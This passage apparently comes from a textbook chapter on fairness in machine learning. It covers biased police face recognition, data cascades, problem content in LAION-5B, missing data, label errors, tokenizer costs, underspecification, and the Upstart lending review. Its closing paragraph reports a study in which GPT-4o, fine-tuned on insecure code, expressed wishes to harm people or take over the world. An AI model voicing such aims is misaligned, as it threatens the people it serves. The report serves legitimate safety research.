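Part of this disparity comes from the model. A single threshold for everyone can produce such different rates only if the software tends to give pairs of different Black women higher similarity scores than pairs of different white women. The most likely source of this tendency is the data or the method that Cognitec used for training, which the laboratory did not examine. The contents of the database cannot be the reason, because the laboratory had balanced it.

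How many people the model's weakness affects then depends on the threshold. Lowering it from 0.80 to 0.70 widened the gap between the false match rates for Black and white women from about 10 percentage points to 57, but cut the ratio between them from almost 100 to about 5. The lower threshold would therefore look fairer if only the ratio were reported, although it wrongly returned a match in 72 per cent of the searches for Black women.

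At a threshold of 0.90, the software produced no false positives but missed more of the people it should have found. Its hit rate was 97.9 per cent for Asian volunteers, 91.3 per cent for white volunteers and 86.9 per cent for Black volunteers.

Police could use a separate threshold for each group, as the bank could in the loan example. As a rough estimate from the laboratory's figures, thresholds of 0.85 for Black women and 0.80 for white women would give hit rates of 98.0 and 98.6 per cent, and false positive rates of 1.2 and 0.1 per cent. Most of the gap would disappear, but removing the rest without losing hits would take a better model. Police would also have to classify each unknown person by race and sex before searching.

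Whom the police search for also creates imbalance. The laboratory recalculated its results as if the search pictures had the same mix of ethnicity and sex as people arrested in England and Wales. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would be about 1 per cent of the people searched for but 9 per cent of the top-ranked false matches, while white men would be 69 per cent of the searches and 29 per cent of the false matches. The laboratory concluded that the mix of search pictures can affect the outcome more than the algorithm's bias.

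These figures probably make the software look better than it is, because the volunteers' pictures were in focus and mostly well posed, unlike many CCTV stills. The groups were small. The rate of 9.9 per cent for Black women is based on about 60 people and has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points.

### What the police did with the results

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports from internal documents that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold, and the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the next month. The two percentages do not show how many of the lost leads were real suspects and how many were false matches.

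The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, will not say what threshold is in use. According to its summary, when a person is in the database, the software at its operational setting finds them in over 99 per cent of searches. In the laboratory's table, the software reaches that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower.

The public heard about the bias in December 2025, some fifteen months after the police chiefs did. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had learned of it only the week before. The ICO called this disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), given its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. People in the custody database could hardly have challenged the fault, since even the regulator did not know about it.

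Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the police database was also running an old version of the software (5.5, when 5.9 was current), and that Cognitec says its updates have greatly reduced bias. The Home Office chose to buy a different algorithm instead. It says independent tests found settings at which the new algorithm has no significant demographic variation, and it planned an operational trial for early 2026.

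The Home Office's main defence of the existing system was that trained officers check every match. It asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to investigate this, and the inspectorate reported in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises coverage in the *Guardian*, some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead and needed further checks. Some users searched with pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

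CaraComp, citing the inspection, reports that police made 291,341 of these searches in the year to March 2026 and that 74 per cent returned at least one possible match. The figure under the stricter threshold was 14 per cent, though the two figures may not cover the same set of searches. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, but nobody knows how many people they had questioned because of a false match.

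On 4 November 2026 the government announced plans for a law on police face recognition and a new oversight body that could enforce standards (Home Office, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, 2026). William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans. But in the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks who will judge whether a particular application works, how technical standards will emerge, and whether the new body will have enough money, all of which a rule on thresholds would depend on.

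### When more data does not help

Despite Microsoft's improvement, adding examples of an underrepresented group does not always close an accuracy gap. Face recognition is usually less accurate for women, who are often a minority in the training data. *How Does Gender Balance in Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* (Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer, 2020) tested whether this imbalance explains the gap by training 42 models on sets with different proportions of men and women. Equal numbers did not produce equal accuracy, and the gap was smallest when the training set contained more men than women.

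A later study by Albiero and colleagues looked for the reason in the photographs. Women's hairstyles cover more of the face on average, and makeup changes its appearance from one picture to the next. When the researchers compared pictures with equal amounts of visible face, women no longer had a higher rate of missed matches. They also found that pictures of two different women tend to be more alike than pictures of two different men, which may explain women's higher rate of false positives. Adding more photographs of the same kind would not remove either cause.

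A larger dataset can make a model worse. In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) studied models that match images with text, trained on either 400 million or 2 billion pairs of images and captions from the web. Given portraits and a list of possible labels, the larger models trained on 2 billion pairs were 65 per cent more likely to label a Black man a criminal than those trained on 400 million. For the smaller models, the same increase in data made that label 20 per cent less likely. More captions from the web bring more of the web's stereotypes, and a larger model may be better able to learn them.

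A team can check whether a shortage of examples is causing errors for a group by adding images of people from that group to a trial training set and seeing whether the errors fall.

### Data cascades

Few teams spend much time on such checks. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 people building AI systems in India, the United States, and East and West Africa, in fields where mistakes can cause serious harm, such as health, farming and wildlife conservation. Ninety-two per cent had experienced at least one data cascade, in which an early problem with data causes a chain of later problems. Forty-five per cent had experienced two or more in a single project.

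The most common cause, a mismatch between tidy training data and the physical world, affected 55 per cent of the interviewees. A model trained on clean images might fail when wind moved a camera or a drop of water landed on the lens. Forty-three per cent had problems because developers had to make decisions about a field they did not know well, such as which medical records to discard. Conflicting incentives affected 32 per cent, for example when a project relied on nurses or field workers to record data on top of their normal jobs, often without extra pay. Poor documentation between organisations affected 21 per cent.

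The 92 per cent figure is not an estimate for machine learning in general, because the researchers deliberately chose high-stakes fields and the interviewees described their own projects from memory. The interviews are more useful for showing how long a problem can stay hidden. Teams usually measured how well the model fitted the data but had no way to assess how well the data represented the world, so they tended to discover a cascade only after deployment, when repairing it could mean collecting the data again.

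### LAION-5B and the contents of a web-sized dataset

Three people can look at every image in a set of 1,270 portraits, but no one had seen more than a tiny fraction of the images listed in LAION-5B, which the German non-profit LAION released in 2022. It consists of 5.85 billion web links to images and their captions, which software had gathered and filtered. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. In 2021, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe had already found pornography and racist and sexist material in a smaller predecessor, LAION-400M.

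In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to images of child sexual abuse. Because viewing such images is generally illegal, Thiel compared digital fingerprints of the linked files with those of known abuse images. He found 3,226 suspected entries, of which child protection organisations had confirmed 1,008. LAION withdrew the dataset. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child protection groups and other organisations.

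Before Thiel's work, nobody could have said whether the dataset contained such material or how much. A datasheet, a standard form on which a dataset's makers record its origins and contents, would not have helped, because the makers did not know either. People whose pictures were in the dataset were not told, so they could not object. The full amount is still unknown, because fingerprints can only identify images that somebody has already reported and many of the original links no longer work. LAION's withdrawal of the dataset did not affect copies that others had downloaded or models they had already trained.

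## Preparing data: missing values, labels and the splitting of text

Before a model can train on most records, a team has to deal with missing values, settle on labels and, if the data are text, split them into pieces the model can process. Changing one of these choices can change which people the model gets wrong, even when its overall accuracy stays the same. Fairness research has concentrated on training instead, as Black and colleagues found in their survey of the field.

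### Changing one step at a time

The Gender Shades audit could show which people the products misclassified but not why, because a finished system combines the effects of every earlier choice. Someone with the system's code and data can build two versions that differ in a single step, train both on the same records and compare their predictions for the same people. Any difference comes from that step or from random variation between training runs.

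Biswas and Rajan (2021), in *Fair Preprocessing*, did this for 69 preparation steps in 37 systems, most of them from the data science website Kaggle. They ran each comparison ten times to average out random variation.

One system used 1,000 German loan records to classify people as good or bad credit risks. It rated women a good risk 0.5 percentage points more often than men, so an audit would have found almost no disparity. But when Biswas and Rajan removed its two preparation steps, it rated women a good risk 11.7 points less often than men. The step mainly responsible selects the six features that score highest on a statistical test. Adding it moved 3.6 per cent of men and 1.1 per cent of women from good risk to bad. This offset a bias that came from the data or the model, so a team that later removed the step for an unrelated reason would have brought the gap back. The test set held only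 about 300 people, so these percentages represent a handful of applicants.

An outside auditor rarely has the access that such experiments need. The results may also apply only to the system tested. For example, the same method of rescaling features favoured different groups in two systems that used different kinds of model. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) therefore proposes a multiverse analysis, in which a team lists its design decisions and trains a model for every combination of options. This captures interactions between steps, but ten decisions with two options each require 1,024 models.

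### Dropping incomplete rows

Suppose a bank has 1,000 loan records, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. Each feature, such as income, is missing for 5 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B, perhaps because more people in group B work for cash. The bank drops every record with a missing value. If values go missing independently across features, the chance that a record with n features is kept is 0.95ⁿ in group A and 0.80ⁿ in group B.

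| Features with gaps | Rows left, group A | Rows left, group B | Group B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| 1 | 760 | 160 | 17% |
| 3 | 686 | 102 | 13% |
| 10 | 479 | 21 | 4% |

With ten such features, the bank loses 40 per cent of group A and 89 per cent of group B. In real data, missing values tend to cluster in the same rows, so the bank would lose fewer rows. The bank could spot the problem by counting the rows it drops from each group.

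The main alternative to dropping incomplete records is imputation, which fills each gap with an estimate, such as the average of the recorded values. A bank may need imputation because it cannot drop a loan applicant who leaves a box blank.

Experiments disagree about whether it is fairer to drop rows with missing values or fill the gaps. In Biswas and Rajan's collection, 20.2 per cent of the rows in a list of Titanic passengers had gaps. Dropping those rows added to the disparity between men and women in predicted survival, and filling the gaps did better. However, the two methods were used in different systems, so this is weaker evidence than swapping them within one system would give. *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019) also favours filling, because filling gives developers a wider choice of trade-offs between accuracy and fairness.

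Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel (2025), in *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques*, found the opposite. They took complete datasets on credit, income and reoffending, deleted values, and tried four ways of handling the gaps with four kinds of model. Dropping rows with gaps gave the smallest disparities on average. Filling gaps with the most common value, or with values from similar records, gave the largest. The best choice often depended on the kind of model. Artificial gaps may not behave like real ones, and the team had first removed 3,620 people whose records had real gaps to get a complete income dataset.

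### Whose average to fill in

A team that fills missing values with an average must decide whose average to use. Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of this choice in *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence*, using the records of 36,296 adults in intensive care. Their model used 67 laboratory tests from the first 24 hours to predict who would die in the following week. Doctors had not ordered every test for every patient, so the researchers compared filling the gaps with the average for all patients and with the average for the patient's own group, keeping the rest of the process the same.

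The team then imagined a hospital that could give priority care to the 30 per cent of patients with the highest predicted risk. The table shows what share of the patients who died would not have received priority care under this policy.

| | Gaps filled with everyone's average | Gaps filled with own group's average |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 27.1% | 45.8% |
| Other patients | 36.6% | 35.0% |
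| Privately insured patients | 43.7% | 59.6% |
| Other patients | 33.6% | 31.0% |

The AUROC for all patients was 0.745 with the average for all patients and 0.744 with averages by ethnicity, so a team that looked only at this measure would have thought the choice unimportant. Even among Black patients it barely changed, from 0.807 to 0.802. The model still ranked Black patients relative to one another about as well, but more of those at high risk fell below the cut-off for priority care. The figures for Black patients are uncertain, with standard errors of 7 to 8 percentage points. The figures for privately insured patients, with standard errors of about 4 points, show that the group that loses is not always the one a team would expect to protect.

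When values are missing at random, filling a group's gaps with its own average is often fairer than using the average for all patients. But it can be less accurate when doctors order a test only for patients they suspect of having a high result. Suppose the recorded results average 8 in a minority group and 6 across all patients, but the minority patients who weren't tested would have averaged 5. Filling their missing results with 8 is then less accurate than filling them with 6.

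Jeanselme and colleagues also simulated a population with a minority of 1,000 people and a majority of 100,000. When they deleted half of the minority's values for one measurement at random, the AUROC for the minority was 0.679 if they filled the gaps with the whole population's average and 0.872 if they used the minority's own average. When the gaps instead depended on another measurement, as they might if guidelines recommend a test only for certain symptoms, the population average did better, with an AUROC for the minority of 0.785 compared with 0.753. The overall AUROC was above 0.99 in all four cases.

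A team cannot tell from real records which method is closer to the truth, because that depends on the missing values. It can still try several methods and compare the error rates for each group, as Jeanselme and colleagues recommend, but few teams do. Jeanselme and colleagues cite a review of machine learning papers on clinical applications, in which only 24 per cent of papers analysed how their handling of missing data affected their conclusions, and fewer than 10 per cent stated their assumptions about why data were missing.

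### Wrong labels and disputed ones

*Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (2025) deliberately added errors to datasets to test data-cleaning methods. For the same number of errors, wrong labels and biased selection of rows hurt the model more than missing values did, because they distorted the relationship between features and outcomes more.

Even the test sets that researchers use to compare models contain labelling errors. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used an algorithm to find suspicious labels in ten popular test sets, then asked people to check them. On average, at least 3.3 per cent of the labels were wrong. Correcting them did not change how the models ranked.

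Label errors can harm a particular group even when they leave the ranking unchanged. In a test set of 1,000 records, for example, 2 per cent of the labels might be wrong for the 900 people in group A and 15 per cent for the 100 people in group B. Overall, 33 labels, or 3.3 per cent, would be wrong. A model that predicted the truth every time would appear to be wrong for 2 per cent of group A and 15 per cent of group B. A fairness audit would find a disparity caused entirely by the labels, and retraining the model to remove it would make the model worse.

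Some data has no agreed correct label. A company might ask three people to judge whether an online comment is offensive and keep the majority's answer. Suppose a phrase is friendly in one dialect and insulting to everyone else, and a fifth of the annotators speak the dialect. If the company picks annotators at random, dialect speakers will form a majority for only about 10 per cent of the comments that contain the phrase. With five annotators per comment, the figure drops to about 6 per cent, so paying for more opinions makes the labels reflect the disagreement less. The test set normally gets its labels in the same way, so the model will look accurate. Keeping each annotator's answer and some information about the annotators would let the company see the disagreement.

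The human ratings that developers use to train chatbots can have the same problem. Raters compare two answers to a question, and a second model learns to score answers by how likely people are to prefer them. If four-fifths of the raters prefer one style and the developer pools their ratings, that style gets the higher score. Training the chatbot to maximise the score then pushes it towards the majority's preference for every user, including those who prefer another style.

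### Splitting text into tokens

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. The developer fixes the tokenizer, the program that splits the text, before training the model. Most tokenizers use byte pair encoding, which typically starts with bytes, the units in which computers store text. It finds the pair that most often occurs together in a sample of text, adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a set size, about 200,000 tokens in recent OpenAI models.

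Common English words therefore become single tokens, while words in languages that are rare in the sample remain split into several. Many non-Latin scripts also start at a disadvantage, because an English letter takes one byte and a letter in Cyrillic, Arabic or Devanagari (used for Hindi) takes two or three.

Early measurements found large gaps between languages. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023) reported that Telugu and Georgian needed up to five times as many tokens as Latin-script languages to express the same content in ChatGPT. *Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026) cites another 2023 study in which some languages needed up to 15 times as many.

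Newer tokenizers have narrowed many of these gaps. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) compared GPT-4's tokenizer with the one OpenAI has used since GPT-4o, on translations of the same sentences. *The African Language Tax* (2026) tested the newer tokenizer on 19 African languages and found a median of 1.88 times as many tokens as English. The table includes the best of the 19, Hausa, and the worst, N'Ko, a West African language with its own script.

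| Language and tokenizer | Tokens, compared with English | Cost of text that costs $100 in English | Text that fits in the context window, compared with English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marathi, GPT-4 | 5.04 times | $504 | 20% |
| Marathi, GPT-4o and later | 1.82 times | $182 | 55% |
| Hindi, GPT-4 | 4.78 times | $478 | 21% |
| Hindi, GPT-4o and later | 1.57 times | $157 | 64% |
| Hausa, GPT-4o and later | 1.35 times | $135 | 74% |
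| N'Ko, GPT-4o and later | 8.92 times | $892 | 11% |

The last two columns follow from the first. Developers usually charge by the token, so at the same price per token, the cost rises in proportion to the number of tokens. The context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once, is also measured in tokens. A window of 128,000 tokens holds about 105,000 words of English but only about 12,000 of N'Ko.

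Part of the gap is avoidable, since tokenizers differ greatly on the same language. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages* (Ovcharov, 2026) found that Greek took 2.29 tokens per word in Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and 5.73 in Alibaba's Qwen3. The Ukrainian word for "responsibility" took four tokens in Google's Gemma 2 and nine in Qwen3. Comparing tokens per word across languages is less reliable, because some languages express in one word what English says in several.

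Customers cannot always inspect the tokenizer that determines their bill. Anthropic does not publish the tokenizer for its Claude models, so *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) had to measure it through the company's free token-counting service, one sentence at a time, in 7,991 requests.

The effect on quality is harder to isolate, because languages that tokenizers split badly also tend to have less training text. Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, trained 123 models with 54 tokenizers, and in their main comparison changed only the tokenizer. They measured how well each model predicted text in 31 languages. The choice of tokenizer mattered most for languages with little training data. Leaving a language out of the sample used to build the tokenizer made predictions worse in all 31. Expanding the sample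 from six languages to 31 improved predictions in 30 of them and made no measurable difference in English.

However, giving small languages extra weight in the sample did not help. When Tamil, one of the languages with the least training text, got the largest share, predictions for Tamil became worse. Meister and colleagues suspect that the models were trained on too little Tamil to learn how to use the additional tokens. If so, collecting more text is part of the remedy. The models had only 1.27 billion parameters and were tested mainly on text prediction, so the effect on practical tasks in larger models may differ.

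Developers can do much of the checking of a tokenizer before they train a model. Meister and colleagues took nine measurements of each tokenizer, such as how many pieces it splits words into, and used them to predict which of two tokenizers would lead to better average predictions across the 31 languages. They were right for 74 per cent of pairs when they used one overall value for each measurement, and for 89 per cent when they measured every language separately.

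## Training: models with the same test score that behave differently

A team can run the same training procedure twice on the same data and get two different models. Training usually starts from random values and takes the examples in a random order. A number called the random seed determines both. Teams seldom have a reason to prefer one seed to another, but D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that the seed can greatly affect how a model handles cases unlike those in its test.

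A training process is underspecified when it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data. These models may behave differently in use, and the team picks one without knowing how it will behave.

### Why an ordinary test cannot choose between the models

Suppose a bank's model gives each applicant the score aJ + bH, where training sets a and b. J is 1 if the applicant has a permanent job, H is 1 if the applicant has lived at the same address for three years, and each is 0 otherwise. In the town where the bank has always lent, the borrowers with permanent jobs are exactly those who have lived at the same address for three years. J and H are therefore equal for every past borrower, and the score depends only on the sum of a and b. A model with a = 1 and b = 0 gives these borrowers the same scores as a model with a = 0 and b = 1.

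The bank's test records come from the same town, so the bank cannot use them to tell the two models apart, however many records it has. The models give different results when the bank opens a branch in a city where many people with permanent jobs have recently moved house. The model that relies on jobs gives these applicants a score of 1, and the model that relies on addresses gives them 0.

Some faults appear whatever random seed is used. Photographs of skin cancers may show ink that doctors drew around suspicious spots, and a model that uses the ink will do better on the test than one that ignores it, so every well-trained model will share the fault. With underspecification, the training process may be able to produce a sound model, but the team has no reason, based on the test, to pick it.

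### Fifty image models and ten retina models

D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification by training a model many times, changing only the random seed or another minor choice. They confirmed that the resulting models had nearly equal test scores, then compared them on stress tests, which test behaviour that the ordinary test does not cover.

The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet. They also took BiT, a larger model already trained on about 300 million images, and trained 30 copies of it further on ImageNet. One stress test used ImageNet pictures with heavy artificial damage, such as pixelation. Another, ObjectNet, used pictures of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table shows the average accuracy and the standard deviation between copies, in percentage points. About two-thirds of copies normally fall within one standard deviation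 of the average.

| Test | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet test | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied over 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on the ordinary test. Picking the copy with the best ordinary test score would not have helped, because that score had no clear relationship with accuracy on damaged pictures. The larger model was more accurate on every test, but its copies still varied.

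Models with equal accuracy also labelled many pictures differently. On average, two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 16 per cent of the pictures in the ordinary test and 51 per cent of those in ObjectNet. If loan models varied in this way, some applicants would be approved or refused because of the random seed, and the bank could give them no better reason for the decision.

The team also tested a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Such models are meant for clinics with too few specialists, which may use cameras that differ from those in the training data. The team trained ten copies that differed only in their random starting values for the last phase of training. Their AUROC varied more on a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. The new camera type had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but a statistical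 check suggested that sample size did not explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the copies gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed on the new type.

For a model that classifies skin conditions, the seed appeared to affect which patients got worse results. D'Amour and colleagues again compared ten copies, this time by skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale. Accuracy for type IV, which made up about a fifth of the test images, varied more between copies than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03). Chance could explain the variation for types II, III and V. One result in four at that level is weak evidence that seeds affect fairness, and the team calls this analysis exploratory. The evidence that seeds affect robustness is much stronger.

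A team can run similar checks before choosing a model. It can compare accuracy between groups, test on data that differ in a known way, or change one input detail that should not affect the output. Running these checks on several copies trained with different random seeds also shows whether a good result comes from the training process or just from one lucky seed.

### Upstart and the search for a fairer model

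If many models are about equally accurate, one of them may have a smaller disparity. American law has given lenders a reason to look for that model. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a lender can discriminate illegally without intending to. A court asks whether a practice disadvantages a protected group, then whether it serves a legitimate business need, and finally whether a less discriminatory alternative would serve that need.

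Upstart's model uses information about applicants' education to set interest rates and approvals for consumer loans made by partner banks. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a campaign group, reported that applicants who had attended colleges that mainly serve minorities paid more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this, but in December it agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund that Relman Colfax would carry out the review. The machine learning company Sentrana and the statistician Bernard Siskin did much of the technical work with the firm.

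Upstart had already stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores. It grouped them by graduates' incomes instead, with an adjustment that made the average for minority-serving colleges equal to the average for other colleges.

The reviewers measured disparity by dividing one group's approval rate by another's. If a lender approves 40 per cent of Black applicants and 50 per cent of white applicants, the ratio is 0.80. They searched for an alternative whenever the ratio fell below 0.90, as it did for Black applicants. Their method, described in Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), was as follows:

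1. Choose a subset of the model's existing features and drop the others.
2. Tune the hyperparameters, the settings that a team fixes before training, to suit that subset.
3. Retrain the model.
4. Measure its error and its disparities, and repeat with another subset.

Thirty features have more than a billion possible subsets, so the reviewers used an optimisation program to decide which to try. Black and colleagues argue that searching only over subsets of features is slow and likely to miss better remedies elsewhere in the lifecycle.

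### How much accuracy the alternative lost

The reviewers also had to decide how much accuracy an alternative could lose. They tested the original model on five portions of the data in turn and estimated that its average error was uncertain by about 10 points either way. They would accept an alternative whose average error fell within that range. Upstart keeps its error measure confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how large a point is.

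Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) compares two alternatives in detail.

| Change from the original model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher, reaching at least 0.90 |
| Loan offers that applicants accept | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

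The reviewers favoured Model 2, which predicted default as well as the original. Its extra error seems to have come from Upstart's other task, predicting early repayment. The profit figures assume that the original model's predictions were exactly right, which the reviewers knew was false.

Another experiment suggested that small differences in error might not last. An alternative model was 8.9 points worse than a baseline on held-back loans from 2014 to 2018, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. But the reviewers had used the later loans to choose which features to drop, so this was not a clean test of performance on future loans.

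The review took almost two years, and safeguards for Upstart's confidential data made the testing much slower than an internal check would have been. By the end, Upstart was using a newer model, because it routinely replaced its model when a candidate proved more accurate. The reviewers therefore recommended that Upstart apply their method to later models instead of adopting Model 2.

Upstart accepted most of the recommendations but not the 10-point allowance, and the review ended in March 2024 without agreement. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) explains that Upstart compares two models on the same portions of data and measures the difference on each. That is the better way to detect a small loss of accuracy, because a difficult portion raises the error of both models. Upstart also argued that its investors are unusually sensitive to accuracy.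 The reviewers replied that a loss can be real and still too small to matter, and that a lender that accepts no loss will rarely, if ever, adopt a fairer model.

The reviewers are right that a lender needs some allowance, but theirs is hard to defend as a measure of what a business can afford, because it depends partly on how much testing the lender does. They calculated that with 15 test results instead of five, the range would shrink from 10 points to about 5, and Model 2 would only just pass.

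### Why the reviewers did not use race in the model

The reviewers could not use many methods from fairness research. US lending law prohibits disparate treatment, which includes using race, or a close proxy for it, as a variable in a credit model. Any method that sets different rules for different racial groups is also legally risky. The reviewers therefore kept race out of the models and used estimates of applicants' race only to measure each model's results and choose between models.

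The legal reason to search for alternatives has since weakened. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator, published a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact. The rule took effect on 21 July and reversed a position of nearly 50 years, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). Lenders still may not use race itself. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that disparate impact still applies to home loans under the Fair Housing Act, and also applies under some state laws, so the change matters most for personal loans, car loans and credit cards. The National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community development organisations sued to overturn the rule on 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued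 Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), an announcement for one of the organisations representing them.

### Changing the data, the objective or the threshold

Where the law allows, a team can use group membership more directly. Researchers sort the standard methods by whether they act before training (pre-processing), during it (in-processing) or after it (post-processing).

Reweighing is a pre-processing method. It gives each training record a weight so that the outcome is no longer associated with the group. For a record from group a with outcome y, the weight is:

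w(a,y) = P(a)P(y)/P(a,y)

Here P(a) is the share of records from the group, P(y) is the share with the outcome, and P(a,y) is the share with both. The numerator is what P(a,y) would be if group and outcome were unrelated. Suppose a bank has 600 records from group A and 400 from group B.

| Group and outcome | Records | P(a)P(y) | P(a,y) | Weight | Weighted records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, repaid | 480 | 0.6 × 0.68 = 0.408 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 408 |
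| A, defaulted | 120 | 0.6 × 0.32 = 0.192 | 0.12 | 1.60 | 192 |
| B, repaid | 200 | 0.4 × 0.68 = 0.272 | 0.20 | 1.36 | 272 |
| B, defaulted | 200 | 0.4 × 0.32 = 0.128 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 128 |

Before weighting, 80 per cent of group A and 50 per cent of group B had repaid. Afterwards, the weighted share is 68 per cent in both groups. During training, an error on a group B borrower who repaid counts 1.36 times as much as normal, and an error on one who defaulted counts 0.64 times as much. The weights may bring the data closer to the truth if the recorded gap came from poor labels. But if the gap was real, the model will tend to underestimate default in group B, and some people will get loans they cannot repay.

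An in-processing method changes what the training procedure minimises. Normally this is the loss, a number that summarises the model's errors. With a constrained loss, the procedure looks for the lowest loss among models whose disparity stays below a limit, for example a gap in false positive rates of at most 3 percentage points. In practice it often minimises a combined quantity:

loss + λ × disparity

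The team chooses λ, the weight given to disparity. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.20 and a disparity of 0.15, and another has a loss of 0.21 and a disparity of 0.03. With λ at 0, training selects the model with the lower loss. With λ at 0.5, the totals are 0.275 and 0.225, so training selects the fairer model. Upstart reports developing a related method, adversarial debiasing, in which a second model checks the main model's results for disparities and feeds back corrections. The reviewers did not check how well it works.

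Post-processing changes how a model's scores become decisions, usually by setting a separate threshold for each group, and leaves the model itself unchanged. Suppose a bank refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 20 per cent, and this wrongly excludes 20 in every 100 reliable borrowers from group A and 5 in every 100 from group B. If only 5 of the 20 in group A have a predicted risk above 30 per cent, raising that group's threshold to 30 per cent lowers its rate to 5 in 100, the same as group B's. This works even if the bank bought the model and cannot retrain it. But an applicant with a predicted risk of 25 per cent now gets a loan in group A and a refusal in group B, the kind of explicit difference in treatment that the Upstart reviewers avoided.

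### When enforcing fairness increases the disparity

Black and colleagues cite earlier research in which such techniques worsened the disparity they were meant to reduce. Wrong labels can cause this. Suppose two groups each contain 100 borrowers who defaulted and 100 who repaid. In each group, the model flags 80 of the defaulters and 20 of those who repaid, so its error rates are the same for both groups. In group A, however, the bank has recorded 25 of those who repaid as defaulters because they paid late. If the model flags these 25 at the same rate as the others who repaid, it flags five of them.

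| | Group B | Group A, before the fix | Group A, after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded defaulters flagged | 80 of 100 (80%) | 85 of 125 (68%) | 100 of 125 (80%) |
| True defaulters flagged | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 92 of 100 |
| Reliable borrowers flagged | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 32 of 100 |

According to the bank's records, the model misses 32 per cent of defaulters in group A and 20 per cent in group B. The bank closes this gap by lowering the threshold for group A. The recorded miss rates are now equal, but the true rates, which were equal before the change, are 8 per cent in group A and 20 per cent in group B. The lower threshold also wrongly flags another twelve reliable borrowers in group A. A fairness constraint during training would push the model in the same direction because it relies on the same labels. Checking a sample of labels in each group would reveal the mistake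 before the bank enforced equal miss rates.

Tuning hyperparameters for fairness can reduce disparity with less loss in test score than adding a constraint. The team trains models with different settings, such as the size of the steps in which training adjusts the model, and includes disparity among the measures it compares. D'Amour and colleagues found that such choices can change how a model behaves outside the test without changing its test score, so tuning may reduce disparity without lowering the score. In the Upstart review, tuning combined with dropping features produced Model 2, which reduced the disparity and predicted default no less accurately. Tuning cannot repair a bad label either. A team that tries hundreds of settings may also pick one that looks fair by luck, so it should confirm the result on fresh records.

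### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

Developers often adapt a language model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. They normally test whether the model has learned the new task, but this can miss changes in its behavior elsewhere. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of computer code with security flaws, then asked it questions unrelated to code. Some of its answers expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world, although the training examples contained nothing of the kind. A version fine-tuned on secure code did not behave this way. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

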